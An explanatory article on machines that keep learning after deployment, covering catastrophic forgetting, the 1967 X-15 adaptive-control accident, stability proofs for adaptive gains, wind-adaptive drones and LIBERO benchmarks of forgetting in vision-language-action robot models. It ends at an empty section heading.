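# How robots and vehicles keep learning after deployment

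## What it means for a machine to keep learning after deployment

A robot or vehicle learns after deployment when data from its use change how it behaves. Without such learning, it keeps behaving as it did when engineers trained, tested and shipped its software. Machines that learn after deployment range from experimental aircraft of the 1960s, which retuned their own controls in flight, to fleets of dozens of robots that share one program. Researchers call the underlying problem continual or lifelong learning. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) define it as learning step by step from a stream of data whose make-up shifts over time, and add that new learning should build on the old without overwriting it.

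### A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen

AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), a web page by a maker of two-armed robots, describes a household robot that brews tea in the morning, makes juice in the afternoon and mixes cocktails at night. It trained at length in a laboratory. In the owner's house, the counter is slightly higher, the fruit varies in shape, and the cocktail shaker is transparent. A person would hardly notice these differences, but the robot's program has only learned to connect images of laboratory kitchens with arm movements that worked there. An arm movement that used to stop just above the counter may now hit its edge, and the program may fail to detect the shaker.

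Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift, meaning that the mix of situations a machine meets in use differs from the mix in its training data. Ordinary testing can miss it because held-back laboratory examples come from the same mix as the training data. The shift continues after delivery, and Mendez Mendez (2023), in *Embodied lifelong learning for decision making*, lists what changes: owners want different things, furniture moves, new appliances arrive, the robot itself goes to another home, and its motors wear.

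An obvious solution is to train on more kitchens. In *$\pi_0$*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) at the company Physical Intelligence took a similar approach on a large scale. They trained one model on a large public dataset and about 10,000 hours of their own robot demonstrations, which covered 68 tasks on seven kinds of robot. They argue that breadth helps because varied data contain more scenes, corrections and recoveries than narrow data. But they report that the broad model performs its tasks only at "rudimentary proficiency", and they trained it further on selected data for hard jobs such as folding laundry.

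Mendez Mendez argued that training in advance would fall short even if the world never changed, because large models make mistakes and a working robot gets steady feedback about its own. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind AGIBOT's page, starts from much the same premise, that some failures are so rare that they appear only in use. These are good reasons to use the evidence a working robot produces, but they do not settle how to use it. A robot could alter its own program overnight in the kitchen, or a company could collect the failures and ship a better version the next month.

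### What changes when a robot learns

A machine's policy is the program that turns what it senses into what it does. In many recent robots, the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training changes. The model of Black and colleagues has 3.3 billion weights. What the network has learned about counters, such as their height, is spread across many weights, which it also uses for other skills.

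A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for models that generate control commands directly, and excludes systems that choose from ready-made skills. A VLA commonly issues its commands in action chunks, which are short sequences of actions generated together. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a chunk for the simulated robot holds 20 actions and lasts one second. Many VLAs produce each chunk with a flow-matching action head, a part of the network that starts from random numbers and shifts them towards a usable movement in a few steps (ten in $\pi_0$, four in *ScaleVLA* (2026)). The head learns which direction to shift them by training on recorded movements blended with noise.

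Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data. It can be limited to a single task or to part of the network. *RoboQuest* fine-tuned an existing VLA separately on each task's demonstrations, so each task had its own final weights. In *ScaleVLA*, which has 552 billion parameters according to the paper's title, the flow-matching training changes only the action head.

The training follows one of two principles. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions, usually those of a person who steers the robot by remote control. It needs examples but no score. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, point out that the policy can at best match its demonstrations and that its errors compound. They compound through distribution shift on a small scale. If the robot grips a cup a centimetre too low, it ends up in a position that no demonstrator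 recorded, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Black and colleagues make a related observation that very clean data contains little about how to recover from mistakes, because skilled demonstrators rarely make them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy to get more reward, using the outcomes of its own attempts. The reward can be as simple as the one Wang and colleagues use, which is 1 when an attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to demonstrate the right movement, so the policy can in principle surpass its teachers. But a single reward at the end of a long task, such as a five-minute tea ceremony, gives almost no information about which movement mattered. AGIBOT notes that a failure late in the task may result from a poor grasp near the start.

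A value function deals with this by predicting, from the present moment, how well the attempt will turn out. If $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at that time, the value is the average total reward still to come while the policy carries on to the end of the attempt at time $T$:

$$V(o_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T\right]$$

Amin and colleagues set up the rewards so that the value function estimates the number of steps left before success, expressed as a negative number that reaches zero when the task is complete. In the attempts they plotted, the estimate rose as the robot made progress and dropped when it made a mistake. The training procedure can use these drops to locate mistakes made minutes before the final reward.

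### Whose experience, and where the change goes

The records from working robots that matter most for learning are rollouts and interventions. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task by the policy itself, whether it succeeds or fails. An intervention is a part of a rollout in which a person takes over and corrects the machine. Imitation learning mostly uses interventions and successful rollouts, while reinforcement learning (RL) can also learn from failures.

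A deployed machine can learn from its own experience, from other machines, and from people. Its own experience best matches the place where it works, but it has to make some mistakes to get that experience. People can supply the correct action directly, but Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe remotely steered demonstrations as expensive and hard to scale. Wang and colleagues observe that any one robot meets only a small part of the situations that a whole fleet meets. Fleet learning pools the experience of many machines to update one policy that all of them then run. The largest training fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) had 96 robots, and its developers added no further expert actions to what the robots gathered. Many systems combine sources. For example, the 16 robots of Wang and colleagues contributed both rollouts and human interventions to one shared store.

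A system can store a lesson from any source in three ways. The way that changes the system least is to adjust a few parameters of a controller, such as how strongly a motor responds to a given error. The machine can make this adjustment on board, within seconds or minutes, without human involvement.

A larger change alters the policy's weights. Robots upload their rollouts, a central computer retrains the policy, and the operator sends the result back as a release, a fixed version of the software for the machines in service. How often this happens varies a good deal. Van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners in industry tend to retrain the entire network from scratch on all their data at intervals, despite the cost, because continued training on a mixture of old and new data often gives unsatisfactory results. Wang and colleagues want a much faster cycle of collecting data, training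 and deploying, because a slow one keeps the policy from responding promptly when conditions change. They are probably right about performance, but the interval between training and release is also when someone can test the new version before it controls a robot, so a shorter cycle leaves less time for testing.

A machine can also learn without changing its policy's weights, by storing notes, maps or recorded episodes that the policy looks up in similar situations. An engineer can read and delete these entries, which nobody can do with a lesson spread over billions of weights, but a wrong entry can still mislead the machine.

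The source of a lesson and the place it is stored are independent. A person's correction about the transparent shaker could end up in the memory of one robot or in the weights of every robot in the fleet, and the second is far harder to undo.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Retraining the weights to teach a robot a new skill can also damage skills it already has. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the kitchen robot only on transparent shakers. Training adjusts each weight to reduce errors with shakers, and ordinary training has no term that protects the values tea-making depended on. Because the two skills share many weights, the robot's tea-making can collapse while it gets better with shakers. Researchers call this sharp loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

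The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with simple arithmetic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums of single digits that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two, while still testing it on the first set. Within one to five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network answered none of those sums correctly. Ratcliff found the same pattern in 1990 with different networks and material.

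Researchers had known that new training would disturb old knowledge, but they were surprised by how much. Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the effects of many small weight changes on earlier tasks might mostly cancel out. The networks also forgot more abruptly than people do. In experiments by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers who learned a second list of word pairs forgot the first only gradually.

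Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if the examples arrive interleaved, so lack of room does not explain the forgetting. French describes each setting of the weights as a point in a vast space. Training on the first task finds a point that works for it, and training on the second moves the network to a point that works for the second but may not work for the first. In some parts of the space, even a small change to the weights ruins what the network knew. He argues that the underlying cause is the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise to cases it has not seen, so an engineer cannot simply remove the shared weights and keep that ability.

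Some of the early results now look less absolute. Hetherington and Seidenberg showed that a network which failed every test on its old material could often relearn it very quickly, so some trace had survived, although later work found cases with no such trace. McRae and Hetherington's result is more relevant to today's robots. When they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain, its later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference. The 1989 network had been trained on only 17 sums before it learned new ones, whereas a modern VLA starts from a huge and varied body of data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) makes a similar claim at a far larger scale. Resistant models can still forget, and how much they forget has to be measured for each model.

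Brains and machines both face the stability-plasticity dilemma. They need plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to hold on to the old. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) explains that a system with too much plasticity keeps forgetting what it had stored, while one with too much stability cannot store new material efficiently. An average score can hide the difference. In an example from van de Ven and colleagues, one model scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second, while a rigid model scores the reverse, so both average 50%. Researchers therefore also measure the drop in performance on earlier tasks.

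Remedies fall into a few main families:

- Replay mixes stored data from earlier tasks into the training on a new one, which imitates interleaved learning at the cost of storage and extra computation.
- Penalty methods estimate which weights mattered most for earlier tasks and make large changes to those weights costly during new training.
- Modular designs give different skills separate parts of the system, so that learning to soak a sponge leaves the part that sets the table alone.

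Mendez Mendez favours modules, partly because people could then write the safety-critical ones, such as obstacle avoidance, by hand and let the robot learn the rest. In 2023 he considered it hopeless to expect one end-to-end model to handle the full variety of household requests. Since then, Wang and colleagues have trained a single VLA on eight tasks, some of them several minutes long. Eight tasks are far fewer than a household requires, but "hopeless" now looks too strong, and he himself conceded that single models often do better where data are plentiful. The drawback of a single model is that every update changes weights that all the skills share.

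### What to ask of a machine that learns

Machines that keep learning after deployment can differ in four ways that affect how useful and how risky they are. The first is what changes, which may be a handful of control parameters, billions of weights, or a memory that someone can read. The second is how often it changes. If a controller adjusts itself every second, a person has no time to test each new setting. The third is whose data drive the change, and whether a few hours of bad data from one robot could alter the behaviour of all the others. The fourth is who checks the changed machine before people rely on it, and whether the test covers the old skills as well as the new one.

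## Aircraft that adjust their own controls in flight

Aircraft used controllers that retuned themselves every second well before robots ran on neural networks. On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up over the Californian desert, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force. The aircraft carried the MH-96, a Honeywell control system that changed its own settings during flight. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the loss as the only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with such a system.

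Aircraft that adjust their own controls in flight use a method engineers call adaptive control. Only a few numbers in the control law change, but they directly affect how the aircraft's control surfaces move.

### How the MH-96 found its gain

A controller's gain sets how strongly it reacts to an error. In the X-15, it was the number of degrees a control surface moved for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. The right gain depends on the pressure of the oncoming air. When the aircraft is low and fast, a small movement of the tail produces a large force, but near the top of a high flight the same movement has almost no effect. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that this pressure ranged from practically zero to about 90 kilopascals over the test programme. The pilot selected the gains on two of the X-15s, while on the third the MH-96 adjusted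 them automatically without measuring the air.

When the pilot moved the stick, the system passed the command through a simple model of how an ideal aircraft would respond. It compared the ideal rotation with the rotation that its gyroscopes measured, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the control surfaces by the result. With a high enough gain, the real aircraft follows the ideal one closely, whatever its aerodynamics. But a feedback loop with delays oscillates when the gain is too high, because each correction arrives late and pushes the aircraft past its target.

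The MH-96 used that oscillation as its guide. It raised the gain until the loop was on the verge of instability and a small, steady oscillation appeared, which engineers call a limit cycle. Then it adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), reconstructed the signal that drove the gain:

$$y = |G_f\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set}$$

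Here $\delta_{ad}$ is the controller's output, $G_f$ is a filter that passes only oscillations near the frequency where instability should first appear, and $k_{set}$ is the largest oscillation the designers would accept. The gain rises when $y$ is negative and falls when $y$ is positive.

The MH-96 worked well for most of its life. It flew 65 times, starting in December 1961, and reached an altitude of 108 kilometres. Engineers once coated one side of the horizontal tail with about a centimetre of experimental heat-resistant material, and the handling did not change. In most phases of flight, pilots rated the aircraft about the same as the two aircraft with fixed gains. They preferred the MH-96 during re-entry because its high gain damped out swings before the air thickened and the deceleration began. NASA concluded that it was the better system for flights out of the atmosphere.

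The method worked only if oscillation reliably indicated too much gain, which it did not always do. The gain should have dropped as the aircraft descended and the tail became effective again, but slack in the control linkages absorbed small oscillations, so the gain stayed at its maximum. The filter also registered turbulence, sharp stick movements and electrical noise as oscillation, so the gain fell when the aircraft needed it.

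The worst problem was that the control surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees a second. If the system commanded faster movement, the surfaces lagged and the corrections arrived even later. A large command could also saturate the electronics, so that the filter no longer detected the oscillation and the gain rose further. The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll. Before its section on the accident, NASA's account describes two flights on which pitch control used all the available surface movement and the pilot briefly lost control in roll.

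Neil Armstrong had a different kind of trouble in 1962, on the fourth test flight of the MH-96. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025), in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, recount that he pushed the stick to lower the nose while an automatic mode worked to hold its angle, and that he strayed far from his planned course. That mode was an autopilot function, separate from the adaptive gain. NASA likewise says that adaptation did not cause most of the odd handling that pilots commented on.

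### The last flight

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct Adams's flight to the second. A B-52 bomber released him at 10:30:07, at an altitude of 13.7 kilometres, and he climbed steeply under rocket power. One minute later, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.

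Adams reported warning lights for his instruments and the computer that fed them. He switched his main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. He then rocked the wings for an experiment but banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, the functions that suppress unwanted rotation. Ground control kept telling him he was looking good.

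The aircraft peaked at about 80 kilometres shortly before 10:33. Adams moved to a stick on his left that fired the small control rockets directly. He should have disengaged the MH-96 then, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. At 10:33:25 controllers on the ground again assured him that he was in good shape. Fourteen seconds later he said that the controls felt "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

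After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down and in a 45-degree dive. It was still about 36 kilometres up, according to figures that Dydek and colleagues compiled. But seven seconds after the spin ended, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, swinging the control surfaces back and forth through their full range as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, under loads of about 15 times gravity vertically and 8 times sideways.

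### How the investigators divided the cause

Barshi and colleagues distinguish the electrical fault that started the accident from what destroyed the aircraft. They say one underlying cause was that managers had not required environmental tests for experimental equipment they did not consider critical to flight. They identify the immediate cause as the combined failure of the aircraft's design and ground control to warn Adams that he might have control problems and false data. They think he would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

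The display contributed because one instrument had two modes that looked much the same. After Adams changed sticks, his inputs matched those of a pilot who had mistaken the precision mode for the normal one. He also had no reliable backup instrument at that altitude once the computer failed.

The investigators note that the MH-96 was known to oscillate near maximum gain and that its design let a fault in the system interfere with the pilot's control. They conclude that the loads from the MH-96's final oscillation broke the aircraft, and that the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had switched the system off. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) describe the accident from an engineering perspective and stress how the electrical, control and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion.

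The original accident board had focused more on Adams himself and suspected vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft, Sometimes the Rocket Plane Wins* reports that the board recommended medical screening for future X-15 pilots and a heading indicator in the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experiments.

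On this account, the controller was not the main reason Adams entered the spin, but it prevented him from recovering. It may also have contributed earlier. At high altitude, the MH-96 switched on the control rockets when its gain was high, and electrical noise lowered the gain. NASA records a case in which noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot fired the rockets by hand. Barshi and colleagues say that Adams had only intermittent use of the rockets while he rocked the wings. The same mechanism could explain this, although that is an inference.

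A fixed gain set equally high would have caused the same final oscillation. But an engineer chooses a fixed gain and can test it beforehand, whereas the MH-96 adjusted its gain automatically, in conditions that nobody had tested.

### A proof of stability, and how noise defeats it

If nobody can test each setting, a mathematical proof that covers all of them is the obvious substitute. A controller much simpler than the MH-96 is enough to see how such a proof works and where it can fail. Let $x$ be an unwanted deviation, such as a rotation that should be zero, and let $x'$ be its rate of change. The machine obeys

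$$x' = ax + u$$

where $u$ is the control action and $a$ is a constant that the engineer does not know. If $a$ is positive, the deviation grows when left alone. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, and raises its gain $k$ for as long as any deviation remains:

$$u = -kx, \qquad k' = \gamma x^2$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how fast the controller adapts. Together these give $x' = (a-k)x$, so the deviation shrinks once $k$ exceeds $a$.

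The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like stored energy. It cannot be negative, and if it never rises, the system cannot run away. Take

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-a-1)^2}{2\gamma}$$

The value $a+1$ is the gain at which the deviation would die away at the convenient rate $x' = -x$. The controller never needs to know it, because it appears only in the proof. Differentiating gives

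$$V' = x\,x' + \frac{(k-a-1)\,k'}{\gamma} = (a-k)x^2 + (k-a-1)x^2 = -x^2$$

The unknown $a$ has cancelled. $V$ can never rise, so $x$ and $k$ both stay within limits. The total of $x^2$ over all time cannot exceed the starting value of $V$, and Barbalat's lemma then shows that $x$ goes to zero. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a lecture course by a Boeing engineer, teaches the subject with the same two tools.

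This result holds for every value of $a$ and every starting gain, a range no flight-test programme could cover. The equations keep $\gamma x^2 + (k-a)^2$ constant, so the final gain depends on the size of the disturbance and does not settle at $a+1$ or any other fixed value. With $a = 2$, $\gamma = 10$, a starting gain of zero and a starting deviation of 1, the gain ends at $2 + \sqrt{14}$, or about 5.7, although anything above 2 would have been enough. A second disturbance of the same size raises it to about 6.9. The gain can never decrease, because $x^2$ is never negative.

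Sensor noise makes this a serious problem. Suppose noise keeps the measured $x$ at a root-mean-square value of 0.1, even when the machine is steady. The average of $x^2$ is then 0.01, and with $\gamma = 10$ the gain climbs by 0.1 a second, or 6 a minute, and never comes down. Engineers call this parameter drift. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a machine without noise, in which $x$ can reach zero and stay there.

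In the equations above, a very high gain does no harm. A real machine has lags that the equations leave out, such as the time a control surface takes to move. Suppose $a = 0$ and each command takes effect 0.05 seconds late. The loop becomes unstable when the gain multiplied by the delay exceeds $\pi/2$, which happens at a gain of about 31. Starting from 1, the gain drifts to that level in about five minutes. Once the oscillation begins to grow, it raises $x^2$, which makes the gain rise faster. The machine would behave normally for most of those five minutes, so it could easily pass a short test.

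The MH-96 did not follow this rule, since it could lower its gain as well as raise it. Its designers had partly addressed the problem by monitoring for oscillation, but they had no proof that this would always work.

There are three usual repairs, and each costs something. A dead zone stops the adaptation whenever $x$ is smaller than some threshold, which the designer sets above the expected noise. The controller then ignores real errors of that size as well. Leakage adds a term that constantly pulls the gain down:

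$$k' = \gamma x^2 - \sigma k$$

In the example, with $\sigma = 0.01$, the noise and the leak would balance at a gain of about 10, safely below 31. During a long calm, however, the gain leaks away. If the machine is unstable on its own, the gain eventually falls below $a$, and the deviation grows until it forces the gain up again. The last repair is to bound the gain, for instance at a maximum of 20. This is simple and effective, but the designer must know beforehand which range contains a good gain and excludes the dangerous ones.

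### The accident simulated with a modern controller

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined whether a controller with these protections would have saved the X-15, first in their 2008 conference paper and again in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). For the conference paper, they simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and had the right tail surface lose 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and fell into a spin while the gains oscillated.

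They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design, which adds adaptive parameters to a conventional controller tuned at ten points along the planned flight. A leakage term switches on only when those parameters exceed a preset limit. The design also handles saturation, which occurs when a control surface reaches the end of its travel. Part of the remaining error then exists only because the surface can move no further, and adapting to that part would increase the parameters needlessly. The controller calculates this part and subtracts it before adapting.

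With the same failure, the new controller completed the manoeuvre almost as well as it did with an undamaged aircraft, but it held the control surfaces at or near their limits for long periods. Dydek and colleagues conclude that with modern controllers, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

That claim goes well beyond what the simulation shows. The 80% loss is an assumption about what the electrical fault did, and the simulation relies on the radio transcript because no flight recordings of the crash were available. The simulated aircraft is controlled through its engine, two tail surfaces and rudder. It lacks the small control rockets that the real aircraft depended on in the thin air where its spin began. An automatic loop also replaces the pilot, so a misread display cannot contribute to the simulated accident. The simulation does show that the paper's controller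 copes with a sudden, severe loss of control on one side, and that the reconstructed MH-96 does not.

The paper also limits how far the simulated surfaces can move but not how fast, and the 26-degree-a-second limit was central to the real aircraft's final oscillation. A stability proof covers only the limits and lags included in the model, and the X-15 had shown which ones to include. Annaswamy and Lavretsky later worked on this problem. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) adds a filter to the control path and modifies the adaptive laws to account for limits on both distance and speed.

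### Drones and legged robots with a frozen network

An adaptive gain can correct for how strongly the controls act, but it cannot represent something as complicated as the airflow around a drone in a gale. A neural network can learn that airflow, but retraining one in flight would bring back the same stability problems on a far larger scale. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) that avoids these problems by splitting the job in two.

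Before the flight, training teaches a network a set of force patterns that turn up in many different winds. The developers then freeze the network. In the air, the controller changes only a small set of coefficients $c$, which say how much of each pattern is present at the moment:

$$\hat{f} = \phi(x)\,c$$

Here $\phi(x)$ stands for the patterns that the frozen network produces from the drone's current motion, and $\hat{f}$ is the estimated wind force, which the controller cancels. The coefficients respond to errors in both the predicted force and the flight path. The update rule includes a leakage term, the same fix used in the simple example.

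The training data covered 12 minutes of flight in winds of up to about 6 metres a second. In Caltech's wind tunnel, the drone then followed its course in winds of up to 12.1 metres a second, about twice as strong as any in training. According to Caltech's announcement, its tracking errors were 2.5 to 4 times smaller than those of comparable adaptive controllers without a deep network. The paper also proves that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to within a bound that depends on the noise, on how fast the wind changes, and on how well the frozen patterns fit the real forces. That fit depends on the training data, so the guarantee is weaker in winds that the data represents poorly, and a wind tunnel cannot produce every kind of wind.

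More recent systems often leave out the explicit coefficients. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno's *RAPTOR* (2025) trained a separate controller for each of 1,000 simulated quadcopters, then trained one small network to imitate them all. The network's 2,084 weights stay fixed in flight, but it uses a memory of recent motions and commands to adjust to the particular drone it is flying. *RAPTOR* tested the network on ten real quadcopters, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining.

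Legged robots adapt similarly. In *RMA* (2021), Kumar, Fu and colleagues trained a walking policy in simulation, along with a second network that uses the robot's last few movements to estimate conditions such as slipperiness or extra load. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) extends the memory to span several attempts, so that a robot with a body not seen in training can fall, try again and walk better. This comes close to learning in the everyday sense, but the improvement is lost when the memory of recent events is cleared.

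These aircraft have very little to forget because their skills are stored in weights that do not change, while the coefficients or short-term memory describe only present conditions. When the wind drops, the drone overwrites its estimate of the wind, but it can make a new one within moments if the wind returns. Developers of large robot models sometimes freeze most of a network during updates for a related reason. The X-15 had the opposite problem during descent, when its gain stayed at a value suited to thin air after the air had thickened.

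Freezing the network also makes the machine easier to verify, because engineers can test the fixed part before flight and bound the rest. That matters in aviation, where regulators have been wary of systems that keep learning in service. However, the machine can only recombine what it learned beforehand. If ice on a propeller produces a force that no mixture of the stored patterns can match, no setting of the coefficients will cancel it. The coefficients also don't affect the drone's goal. A kitchen robot built this way could adjust its grip to a heavier kettle within a second, but if its frozen network can't detect a transparent cocktail shaker, someone has to retrain the weights.

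## What a robot forgets when it learns ten tasks in a row

Retraining a robot's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting. Researchers measure it by teaching a robot a series of tasks and retesting it on the earlier ones. In 2026 several groups did this with large pretrained models. Some found almost no forgetting, while others saw robots lose most of what they had learned before the latest task. The training method explains most of the difference.

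### The LIBERO test

Most of these groups used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 in which a robot arm handles household objects. Each suite they used has ten tasks. In LIBERO-Object, the arm puts a different grocery item into a basket in each task. In LIBERO-Spatial, it picks up a black bowl from ten places, such as the stove or a drawer. LIBERO-Goal varies the action, from turning on the stove to putting a wine bottle on a rack. LIBERO-10 has longer and more varied tasks, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door.

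Huihan Liu, Changyeon Kim and colleagues ran all four suites for *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*. In each suite, they trained a policy to imitate demonstrations of the first task, then continued training the same weights on the other nine tasks, one at a time. After each task, they tested the policy on every task it had trained on so far.

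They summarise the losses as negative backward transfer (NBT), the average drop in success on earlier tasks once the robot has learned later ones. Let $s_k(j)$ be the success rate on task $k$ after training has reached task $j$, and let $N$ be the number of tasks. The average drop $d_k$ on task $k$, and the NBT of the whole sequence, are then

$$d_k = s_k(k) - \frac{s_k(k+1)+\dots+s_k(N)}{N-k}, \qquad \mathrm{NBT} = \frac{d_1+d_2+\dots+d_N}{N}$$

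Suppose a robot learns three tasks. Its success rate on task 1 is 0.9 just after learning it, 0.6 after task 2 and 0.3 after task 3. The drops from 0.9 are 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.45. Its success rate on task 2 falls from 0.8 to 0.6 after task 3, a drop of 0.2. No task follows task 3, so the formula gives no value for it. If it is counted as zero, NBT is (0.45 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.22.

A robot that learns badly can still get a good NBT. If its success rate on a task falls from 0.4 to zero, that adds only 0.4 to the sum, while a fall from 0.9 to zero adds 0.9, even though the robot has lost the whole skill in both cases. A robot that never learns anything has an NBT of exactly zero, so NBT means little without the success rate.

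Some papers compare only the first and last scores on each task. By that method, the robot in the example loses 0.6 on task 1 and 0.2 on task 2, an average of 0.4, which is nearly twice the NBT above. Readers comparing forgetting scores from different papers therefore have to check which formula each paper uses.

### Two ways to protect old skills

Liu and colleagues used a simple version of experience replay, the rehearsal of old examples during new training:

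1. When the policy finishes a task, the program stores 1,000 randomly chosen samples from that task's demonstrations, about 20% of the total. Each sample pairs what the robot sensed with what the demonstrator did.
2. During training on the next task, half of the examples come from the new demonstrations and half from the store.
3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on this mixture. If a change helps with the new task but spoils an old one, the error on the old examples rises and later adjustments push the weights back.
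4. The program adds 1,000 samples from the new task to the store and moves on.

By the tenth task, nine old tasks share half of the training, so each accounts for about one example in 18.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a penalty method and needs no stored examples. After each task, the program runs the policy on that task's data and measures how strongly the probability of the correct actions responds to a small change in each weight. The average squared response is the importance $F_i$ of weight $i$, which statisticians call Fisher information. Training on the next task then minimises

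$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*}\right)^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value weight $i$ had after the earlier task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The effect is like attaching a spring to each weight, stiff for important weights and slack for the rest. With $\lambda = 2$, moving a weight of importance 100 by 0.1 adds 1 to the total. Moving a weight of importance 0.01 by the same amount adds 0.0001. New learning should therefore go mainly into weights that earlier tasks hardly used.

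### Pretrained models with and without old data

Liu and colleagues compared two pretrained VLAs with about 3 billion weights each, $\pi_0$ and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, with small policies trained from scratch. With 1,000 stored samples per task, GR00T had an average success rate of 0.919 and an average NBT of 0.027 over the four suites. A small transformer with about 15 million weights had an average success rate of 0.585 and an average NBT of 0.245. The average NBT for $\pi_0$ was −0.016, so it got slightly better at old tasks while learning new ones, though that difference is within the variation between runs.

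Without stored data, the pretrained models forgot most of what they had learned. The table gives the NBT for each method on two of the suites.

| Model and suite | No protection | EWC | Replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Object | 0.752 | 0.766 | 0.004 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-10 | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.082 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-Object | 0.696 | 0.608 | −0.007 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 0.562 | 0.543 | −0.070 |

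Without protection against forgetting, GR00T's success rate on LIBERO-Object was 0.964. That rate must have been measured around the time the model learned each task, because a model that forgets this much could not still succeed 96% of the time after learning all ten.

EWC reduced the same success rate to 0.826, making new tasks harder to learn, and did not preserve any of the old ones. A plausible reason is that EWC estimates importance at the old values of the weights, usually for each weight separately, and those estimates may no longer hold once training has moved many weights together. Replay tests the policy directly on old examples, so it works regardless of where the weights have moved.

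The paper's title needs a qualification, because the pretrained models resisted forgetting only when training included replay of earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues froze GR00T's vision and language parts and trained only its action head, but without replay it still lost most of its skills. Freezing works for Caltech's drone because the few numbers that change in flight describe only the current wind, whereas GR00T's action head also stores what the robot has learned.

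Pretraining reduced the amount of old data needed to limit forgetting. With 100 stored samples per task, about 2% of the data, the average NBT on the three simpler suites was 0.117 for $\pi_0$ and 0.184 for GR00T, compared with 0.46 to 0.52 for the small policies. On the more varied LIBERO-10, however, GR00T's NBT was 0.525 with the same number of stored samples. With ten samples per task, or 0.2%, both pretrained models forgot heavily, and on LIBERO-10 every policy lost nearly all of its earlier success.

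Liu and colleagues trained three versions of $\pi_0$ with the same architecture to isolate the effect of pretraining. One started from the full robot model, one from a model pretrained only on images and text, and one from random weights. With 1,000 stored samples, even the version that started from random weights had an NBT slightly below zero. But its average success rate over three suites was only 0.655, against 0.863 for the full model and 0.899 for the model pretrained on images and text. So with a large store, pretraining mostly helped the model learn, and pretraining on robot data gave no extra benefit. The versions differed in forgetting when the store was small.

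Model size also affects forgetting. Among versions of $\pi_0$ trained from scratch, the smallest had an NBT of 0.11 and the largest −0.05. The gap between GR00T and the small transformer therefore reflects differences in both size and pretraining.

### Skills that come back quickly

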